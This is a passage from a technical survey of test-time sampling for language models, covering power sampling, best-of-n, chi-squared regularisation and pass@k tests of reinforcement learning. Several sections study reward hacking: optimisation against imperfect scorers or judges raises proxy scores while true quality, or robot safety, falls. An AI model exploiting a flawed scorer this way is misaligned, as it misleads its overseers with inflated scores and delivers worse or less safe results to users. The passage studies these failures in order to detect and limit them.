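| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

The method came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 without any training, which is striking. But low temperature alone, which adds no computation, produced 60% to 80% of the MATH500 gain for each of the three models tested. Much of the 59.8-point lead on HumanEval also comes from a weak comparison model, because GRPO training had made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming.

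The HumanEval baselines are also uncertain. Karan and Du report 32.9% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, while Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, report 64.0%. Differences in prompts or code extraction may explain the gap. Power sampling improved on the lower baseline by 29 points and on the higher one by 12.

### Faster samplers

Power sampling is slow even on hardware that could generate many responses at once, because each accept-or-reject decision has to finish before the next begins. In 2026, researchers tried several ways to speed it up.

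Ji and colleagues drop the accept-or-reject steps. They generate eight short trial completions for each of eight candidate continuations and use these to estimate the sum over continuations that low temperature ignores. In the case where Metropolis-Hastings was slowest, their method cut the time per prompt from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, described in the section on steering, with 64 partial responses weighted by the power distribution. They raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens to stop a few responses from dominating too early, which added 2.2 points on MATH500 in one test.

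The table shows the comparison by Azizi and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B. Times are for MATH500, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 60.7% | 21.7% | 64.0% | 1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 72.0% | 1.2 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 70.6% | 84.5% | 31.8% | 76.2% | 28.3 |
| Trial completions | 70.8% | 82.5% | 32.8% | 75.6% | 2.5–3.5 |
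| Sequential Monte Carlo | 71.5% | 84.8% | 33.3% | 78.1% | 1.6 |

The wait in the last row is short because the GPU writes the 64 responses in parallel, but generating them all still takes a lot of computation. A busy server would have less spare capacity to run them in parallel.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep Metropolis-Hastings but regenerate only around tokens where the model is uncertain, and skip blocks where it is confident throughout. The method ran up to 12.6 times faster, with the best or joint best accuracy in five of nine settings. It leaves out some correction terms, so it only approximates the power distribution. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two chains, one with a low α for exploration and one with a high α, and occasionally swaps their responses.

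Training can remove most of the computation needed per request. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power samples for 500 mathematics problems. At low temperature, the trained model solved 72.2% of MATH500 and the original solved 68.3%. Power sampling from the original solved 71.4%. *Sharpen Without Search* trains on candidates from the model being trained, weighted by the power distribution of a frozen teacher. One response from the trained model scored 2.4 and 3.5 points above published results for power sampling with 64 candidates.

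### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers never reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. If so, the results above may not show that this distribution is a good target for reasoning.

With α = 4, the Metropolis-Hastings chains accepted almost no changes except those that raised the probability, and they got stuck. In the sequential Monte Carlo sampler, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final 64 responses had only six distinct beginnings among them. On one MATH500 question, raising α from 1.5 to 4 hardly changed how likely the sampler's responses were, although a correct sampler should give clearly more likely responses at a higher α. The method based on trial completions has a similar weakness, because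 the probabilities of long completions differ so much that the most likely one determines nearly the whole estimate.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler procedure, which generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaces all but the four most probable so far with copies of those four. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo, 63.1% for low temperature and 39.0% for ordinary sampling. On the instruction-tuned version, the simple procedure and sequential Monte Carlo tied at 76.9%. The simple procedure did worse on GPQA, by 1.5 to 3.2 points, but no sampler beat low temperature there by more than a point.

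So the gains on mathematics probably come from selecting likely text during generation, and the exact target matters little. This helps anyone who only wants better answers, because selection is easier to build.

Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly, to test whether a sampler that reached this target would do better. The instruction-tuned Qwen model reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried on that model. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6% on MATH500, below sequential Monte Carlo's 46.6%. The Qwen model without instruction tuning collapsed into very short answers.

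The collapse toward short responses follows from the definition of the power distribution. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so any particular long response is far less likely than a short one. Long responses dominate ordinary sampling only because there are so many of them, and the power distribution gives less weight to probability spread across many responses. Existing samplers avoid the collapse because they only approximate the power distribution. Instruction tuning seems to help because it teaches the model a sensible length.

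### A test on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's method on newer models and on AIME competition problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They compared it with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and with always taking the most likely token.

| Model and benchmark | Most likely token | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
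|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

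Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, about a fifth to a quarter of GRPO's gain. Karan and Du reported much larger gains, but they measured them against sampling at temperature 1, where base models do badly. Against low-temperature sampling, their gains on the same benchmark were 3.0 to 7.8 points, closer to Zhang and colleagues' result.

The method gave no consistent gain on AIME. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The method is prone to repetition because a phrase that has already appeared several times is very likely to appear again.

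The sampler may be partly responsible for the failure. Zhang and colleagues kept 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, so with the higher length limit each block would be 512 tokens long instead of 192. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more attempts. More attempts would also take more compute, and the method already uses the most compute on long answers.

### When likelihood tracks correctness

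*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows that as α rises, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the log-probability under the current power distribution. Raising α therefore helps as long as better responses tend to be more likely. When the paper tested a network with random weights as a control, power sampling made its outputs more likely, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

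The covariance can change sign as α increases. Suppose half of a model's probability is spread evenly over 1,000 garbled responses, three correct responses have probability 0.1 each, and one plausible wrong response has 0.2. Accuracy rises from 30% at α = 1 to 49% at α = 1.5 because sharpening takes most of the probability away from the garbled responses. It then falls to 43% at α = 2 and 16% at α = 4 as probability concentrates on the wrong response.

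Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that likelier answers were often more accurate across different prompts in a dataset, but that probability was a poor guide among responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison power sampling depends on. Yet *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* reports that accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 68.0% when choosing the response with the highest average log-probability per token out of four ordinary samples. Samples from a base model at temperature 1 include many that become incoherent, and a low probability may be enough to identify those. Telling a sound solution from a coherent but mistaken one is harder, which may explain the apparent conflict.

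Picking the likeliest of several finished responses is the simplest form of self-scoring, and it can rival power sampling. In the same experiment, the likeliest of four low-temperature samples scored 75.6%, compared with 71.4% for a single power sample. Accuracy also depends on how one computes the score. When Talwar and colleagues chose among 16 low-temperature responses from Qwen2.5-7B, using the average log-probability per token gave 67.2% on MATH500. Using the total log-probability, which favours short responses, gave 62.6%, slightly worse than not choosing at all.

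Majority voting is also a strong alternative when identical answers can be counted. In tests by Ji and colleagues, a vote over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.9% of MATH500, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler. With Qwen2.5-7B, the power sampler did better, solving 70.8% compared with 67.0% for the vote.

Sharpening helps less when training has already sharpened the model. On a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, Ji and colleagues' sampler added only 1.0 to 3.1 points across three benchmarks. Sharpening can also interfere with trained behavior. Azizi and colleagues found that low temperature reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, which is tuned to reason at length, from 88.1% to 86.5% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 40.8% on HumanEval. They attribute the drop to sharpening from the first token, which cuts the reasoning short. Their method, which increases α gradually, avoided the loss.

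A team can check whether favoring likely answers helps on its own task by auditing log-probability like any other scorer, using low-temperature samples. If the most likely response to a prompt is right no more often than a randomly sampled one, a more elaborate sampler is unlikely to help.

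## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A single large scoring error can spoil best-of-n. Suppose that in the four-response example the scorer rates A, B and C correctly but rates D at 1.0, when its true reward is 0.1. D then has the highest score, so best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n samples.

| n | Chance of returning D | Mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
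| 1 | 5% | 0.435 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.945 | 0.441 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.996 | 0.130 |

The true reward peaks at n = 5, and from n = 20 onwards it is lower than for a single sample. The mean score keeps rising as n increases, so it doesn't show this decline.

Other methods have the same problem. With this scorer, the tilted distribution reaches a true reward of 0.579 at a β of about 0.19, but only 0.519 at β = 0.1, and its true reward approaches 0.1 as β goes to zero. Repeated training can pass the peak quickly. One perfect round of imitating best-of-8 would raise the true reward to 0.562, but a second round would imitate best-of-64, which has a true reward of 0.130.

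### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the proxies, using a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments.

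Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The gain in true reward followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each method and reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If best-of-n peaks at 2 nats (n of about 19), it is no better than a single sample at 8 nats (n of about 8,100). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

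Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the true reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

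The problem also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove the effect.

The 2022 study left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers found the best n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

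The highest achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise it by 40%. The fit stayed good both when simulated annotator noise flipped a third of the labels and when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

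The theory also suggests how far to optimise. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the theory's bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons support between three and ten times as many samples. The theory does not give the number of samples to start from, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, which nobody knows in advance.

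### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the scores does not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises by a fixed share of every increase in the score. That share is half when the true reward and the noise have equal variance. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be unusually large among the highest-scoring responses.

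Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normally distributed. With few samples, the higher mean usually wins. With many, the larger spread wins, because it produces more extreme scores. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. The wrong answers catch up at around

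n = exp( (μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²) )

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turning point is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the turning point is about 3,000. The formula gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that a small change in spread can move the turning point a lot.

A scorer can therefore rank most pairs correctly and still fail at large n, as in the five-response example from the section on scorers. With many samples, the result depends on the few highest-scoring responses, which random pairs seldom include.

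An average over many tasks can hide worse results on some of them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested best-of-n on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With a deliberately imperfect scorer, raising the number of candidate actions from 1 to 75 increased safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% over 60 cases, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. But in one group of human-safety tasks, chosen because it showed the problem clearly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%.

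### The ceiling set by false positives

Tests that only pass or fail an answer cause a different problem. Suppose 20% of samples are right and pass, 5% are wrong and pass, and the rest fail. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but a passing answer is still right only 80% of the time. Accuracy is 61% with five samples, 75% with ten, and never exceeds 80%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. They selected programs using the original unit tests, then checked whether those programs were correct using a much larger set of hidden tests. In one false positive, a program that should have kept only the positive numbers in a list also turned fractions into whole numbers. The program passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

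Weaker models produced more false positives. For several of them, even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's first answer was correct more often than their answers that passed the test. These models are old, but the same reasoning applies to any model and any test that sometimes passes wrong answers.

The share of false positives also tends to rise with the number of attempts when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance per attempt of a right answer and no false positives. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance per attempt of a right answer that passes and a 3% chance of a wrong one that passes. After one attempt per task, about 6% of the passing answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, 37.5% are wrong, because the extra attempts go almost entirely to the hard tasks.

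This matters most when a wrong answer is more harmful than no answer. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is three attempts per task, and making unlimited attempts is worse than making none. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. At the same ratio, the best limit for every model was five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free. If false positives did no harm, this limit would disappear, but the ceiling on accuracy would remain.

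Fine-tuning on answers that pass the tests also trains the model on the wrong answers that pass. In the first example, one in five training answers would be wrong.

### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much reward any selection method can guarantee with an imperfect scorer. They measure a method's regret, which is how far its mean true reward falls below that of a target distribution q* that gives good responses.

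Two quantities determine the answer for a given prompt. The first is ε², the scorer's mean squared error on samples from the base model. The second is the coverage coefficient,

κ = average of q*(y)/p(y) over responses drawn from q*

If the target always returns response C, which has base probability 0.15, κ is 1/0.15, or 6.7. Rarer good responses give a larger κ.

A scorer can be accurate on ordinary samples but very inaccurate on the rare responses that a method selects. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average absolute error on responses from q* is at most √(κε²). Someone who knows only ε² cannot tell whether the errors fall on good or bad responses. Huang and colleagues prove that every method therefore has cases where its regret is at least a quarter of √(κε²), however many samples it draws.

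For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most about

κ/n + √(nε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include something as good as the target. The second grows because best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by up to n. Its own coverage coefficient can therefore be as large as n, which exposes it to errors of up to √(nε²).

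The best n balances the two terms. With κ = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 samples, and both terms are 0.1. The lowest regret any method could guarantee is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every choice of n, there are cases where the regret of best-of-n is at least proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lowest regret a method could guarantee is proportional to ε. In other cases, the regret of best-of-n grows as √(nε²) once n is too large.

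An important exception is when q*(y)/p(y) is never much larger than its average. The chance of missing a good response then falls exponentially with n, and a well-chosen n comes close to the ideal. This happens when answers are simply right or wrong, because the natural target is then the base model restricted to right answers, and the ratio is the same for all of them.

### Chi-squared regularisation

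Huang and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with one that grows faster when a response's probability rises a long way. The new objective is

(average score under q) − (β/2) × (average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over base-model samples)

Its solution multiplies each base probability by

w(y) = max( 0, (score − c)/β )

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in proportion to the score above the cutoff, whereas the tilted distribution's weight grows exponentially. A response with a slightly higher score therefore gets only a slightly higher weight. The procedure is as follows:

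1. Draw n responses, score them, and find the c for which the weights average 1.
2. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with probability w(y) divided by the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first one accepted. If none of n responses is accepted, return one more sample from the base model.

With the faulty scorer in the four-response example and β = 0.1, c is 0.47. The weights are 0 for A, 0.3 for B, 4.3 for C and 5.3 for D, which makes their probabilities 0, 0.09, 0.645 and 0.265. The second step takes 5.3 draws on average. The mean true reward is 0.652, compared with 0.579 for best-of-5. This method returns D slightly more often than best-of-5 does, but its mean is higher because it returns A or B only 9% of the time, compared with a third of the time for best-of-5.

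For a suitable β, the regret is at most a constant times √(κε²), which matches the lower bound. Once n is large enough for the chosen β, drawing more samples cannot push the true reward below a guaranteed level. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/β, while the same accept-or-reject procedure for the tilted distribution can need exp(1/β) samples, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The experiments used GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over single samples from Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models of increasing size. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and the chi-squared method used at most that many.

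| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chi-squared | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, chi-squared | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than a single sample. Many of the other differences are within the margins of error, about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues reported its best β but fixed n for best-of-n at a value far past the peak for some scorers. They suspect the gains are small because all three tasks have right-or-wrong answers, and on such tasks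 best-of-n with a well-chosen n already does nearly as well as possible.

### When win rate is the goal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict because, as the section on best-of-n explained, they judge a method by its win rate and a scorer by its pairwise error, e, the rate at which it misranks pairs of base-model samples. They show that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most about

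n·e + (the share of the target's probability that lies above n times the base model's)

again leaving out constants and logarithms. For a target that always returns C, the second term is 1 − 0.15n, which reaches zero at n = 7. No other method of sampling and scoring can guarantee a better trade-off between the two terms.

A scorer's squared error can be large when its pairwise error is small, and vice versa. If a scorer ranks every response correctly, multiplying its scores by ten can make the squared error very large, but the pairwise error stays at zero and best-of-n makes the same choices. Conversely, if many responses have almost equal true rewards, tiny errors in the scores are enough to change their order, so the pairwise error is large even though the squared error is negligible.

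The choice of goal, a high mean reward or a high win rate, matters even more. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare responses with very different true rewards, which can change the mean a lot but hardly affect how often one response beats another. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good mean reward. Their result therefore suits a chat service that wants people to prefer its answers. The mean is the safer guide where one terrible response could outweigh many slightly better ones. With right-or-wrong rewards, the two goals are equivalent, and both analyses find that best-of-n with the right n is close to optimal.

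They also agree that making n too large does harm. In the four-response example with the faulty scorer, the true win rate peaks at 64% at n = 4 and drops to 6% at n = 64.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the chi-squared method. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M by score. M limits how strongly the method selects, so N can grow without causing over-optimisation. In the example, with M = 5 and a large N, the method returns C three times in four and D otherwise, for a mean true reward of 0.70. M still needs tuning, because M = 10 gives 0.50 and M = 20 gives 0.10. Sriraman and Block prove that their method has the same kind of guarantee as a well-tuned best-of-n, and that the chi-squared method can do far worse on win rate. They still expect most people to keep using best-of-n, which needs just as much tuning but fewer samples.

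### Spotting the problem

The most reliable sign of over-optimisation is a score that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality levels off or falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A separate panel of judges graded the results. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together, and the panel's score was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The stronger judge cost much more to run, which is why many teams choose a weak one.

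The record of accepted answers during training cannot show on its own whether accuracy is improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with a small neural network trained on a scorer that accepted some wrong answers. When 30% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, the acceptance rate rose throughout training, but so did the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and accuracy eventually fell. The same acceptance record was consistent with several different histories of accuracy, and only independent checks on some of the accepted answers could distinguish between them. Checking more kinds of wrong answer in advance left fewer wrong answers at the end.

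The independent measure, or held-out scorer, has to make different mistakes from the scorer in use, as in the audit described earlier. It should also grade the responses that the method selects, because average accuracy on ordinary samples is weak evidence about them. Results for separate groups of tasks can show a drop that the overall average hides, as in the robot experiments.

### Choosing how far to go

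For best-of-n, the simplest approach is to plot true reward against n with the formula for V(N) from the section on scorers. When several values of n do about equally well, the smallest is the best choice because it uses less compute and leaves some margin if the scorer is worse on new prompts. For training, the equivalent is to save checkpoints, grade each one with the held-out scorer and keep the best. The final result should be measured on different prompts from those used to choose n or a checkpoint, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

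Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, but only once. It first converts each proxy score to u, the share of responses that score lower. The true reward of best-of-n is then the average of r(u) × n·u^(n−1) over all values of u from 0 to 1, where r(u) is the true reward at that rank. At the peak, a small change in n makes no difference, so HedgeTune looks for the n at which the average of

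r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1)

is zero. It can tune the temperature of soft best-of-n in a similar way.

The algorithm relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n changes. The theorem is too strong as stated. For example, if responses are wrong in the bottom half of scores, right from the 50th to the 90th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.9th, and right in the top 0.1%, the accuracy of best-of-n rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at about n = 45, and then climbs towards 100%. One turning point is probably the usual case, but computing the whole curve first is safer than trusting a single solution.

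Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft best-of-n as a hedge, because raising its temperature weakens the selection without discarding samples. In one test, they altered a proxy so that it misranked only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. When n was about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature had a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution's at the same mean score. Best-of-Poisson then gives nearly the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence, with only one number to tune.

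In a more realistic test, small proxy reward models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning n or the temperature prevented the drop in true reward. With some proxies, selecting for a higher score lowered the true reward from the start, so the best setting was no selection.

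## Testing whether a method finds new answers or makes old ones likelier

Researchers still disagree about how often reinforcement learning lets a model find answers that its base model practically never would. This matters to a team with a good scorer and money for many samples. If training only makes the base model's existing answers more likely, the team could get the same answers by sampling the base model many times and keeping those that score highest.

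### How the test works

The usual test draws k responses per problem from the model before and after training, with the same prompts and settings, and compares pass@k at small and large k. Suppose training raises the chance of a right answer to one problem from 2% to 50%. Pass@1 rises by 48 points, but pass@256 was already 99.4% and hardly changes. If the chance instead rises from one in a million to 2%, pass@1 rises by only two points, but pass@256 goes from almost zero to 99.4%. If the trained model's lead shrinks as k grows, this suggests that training made old answers likelier. A lead that lasts or widens suggests that the model can now find answers it almost never produced before.

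The result depends on k, the number of samples, because almost every string has some probability under the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. "New" can therefore only mean that the base model doesn't find the answer within a stated number of samples.

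A finite k also misses rare successes. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will fail all of 256 attempts 28% of the time. If two separate batches of 256 are drawn from that model, there is a 40% chance that only one of them contains a solution, so some of the problems that a model seems to gain or lose in training are due to sampling noise. Comparing two batches from the base model shows how many such differences arise without any training.

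Lucky guesses matter more as k grows. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would hit the right one at least once 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Real models favor some answers over others, so the rate for any one problem could be much lower or higher. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The shares were lower on hard AIME problems, at 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Programs that must pass many tests are much harder to get right by luck.

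A grader that checks format can also make a change of format look like a new ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a grader that required the answer inside a particular wrapper. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of responses that used the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. When the grader ignored the format, accuracy changed much less.

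### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues applied the test to mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

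In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
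| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On new problems, pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 training steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. Five other training algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's. The highest pass@1 among the six was 28.1%, which is 41 points below the base model's pass@256, so pass@1 could still rise a lot just by making the base model's correct answers more likely.

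The models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. Reduced variety explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

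They also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, because it gives them a high average probability per token. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from two AIME problems and an average over tokens can hide a single decisive step. Perplexity, the usual form of this average, rises by only 1.4% if the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million instead of 100%.

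Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems on which a small mathematics model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before training, the model solved 60% of them within four samples and all of them within 64. But GSM8K is easy by current standards, and a base model has the best chance of matching a trained one on easy problems.

### Gains hidden by losses

A flat or falling pass@k can hide new successes if the model has lost others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared results on individual questions, with up to 16,384 samples for each question. Among the models they tested was one from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which argued that much longer training expands what a model can solve. The ProRL recipe periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer keeps the model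 close to its starting point.

Of 3,404 questions, the starting model and the later of two ProRL checkpoints both solved 2,388 and both failed on 793. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain this imbalance. Lucky guesses might explain some of it, because several of the trained models gave less varied final answers and so had fewer chances to guess right.

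Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including a hard form of graph colouring, an earlier ProRL checkpoint kept its lead up to the largest number of samples. On a task about counting animals' legs, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. Long training therefore seems to let a model solve some new problems but lose the ability to solve others. The larger models in the study, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, also lost more questions than they gained, though by smaller margins.

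Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the losses by where training spends its effort. If a problem has success probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k × (1 − p)^(k−1)

Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 40%. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already above 99.9999%, so further training on the problem cannot usefully raise it. Training usually draws about eight responses per problem, and if even one of them is correct, more training on that problem will probably raise its pass@256 very little. It still concentrates the model on the solutions it finds most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

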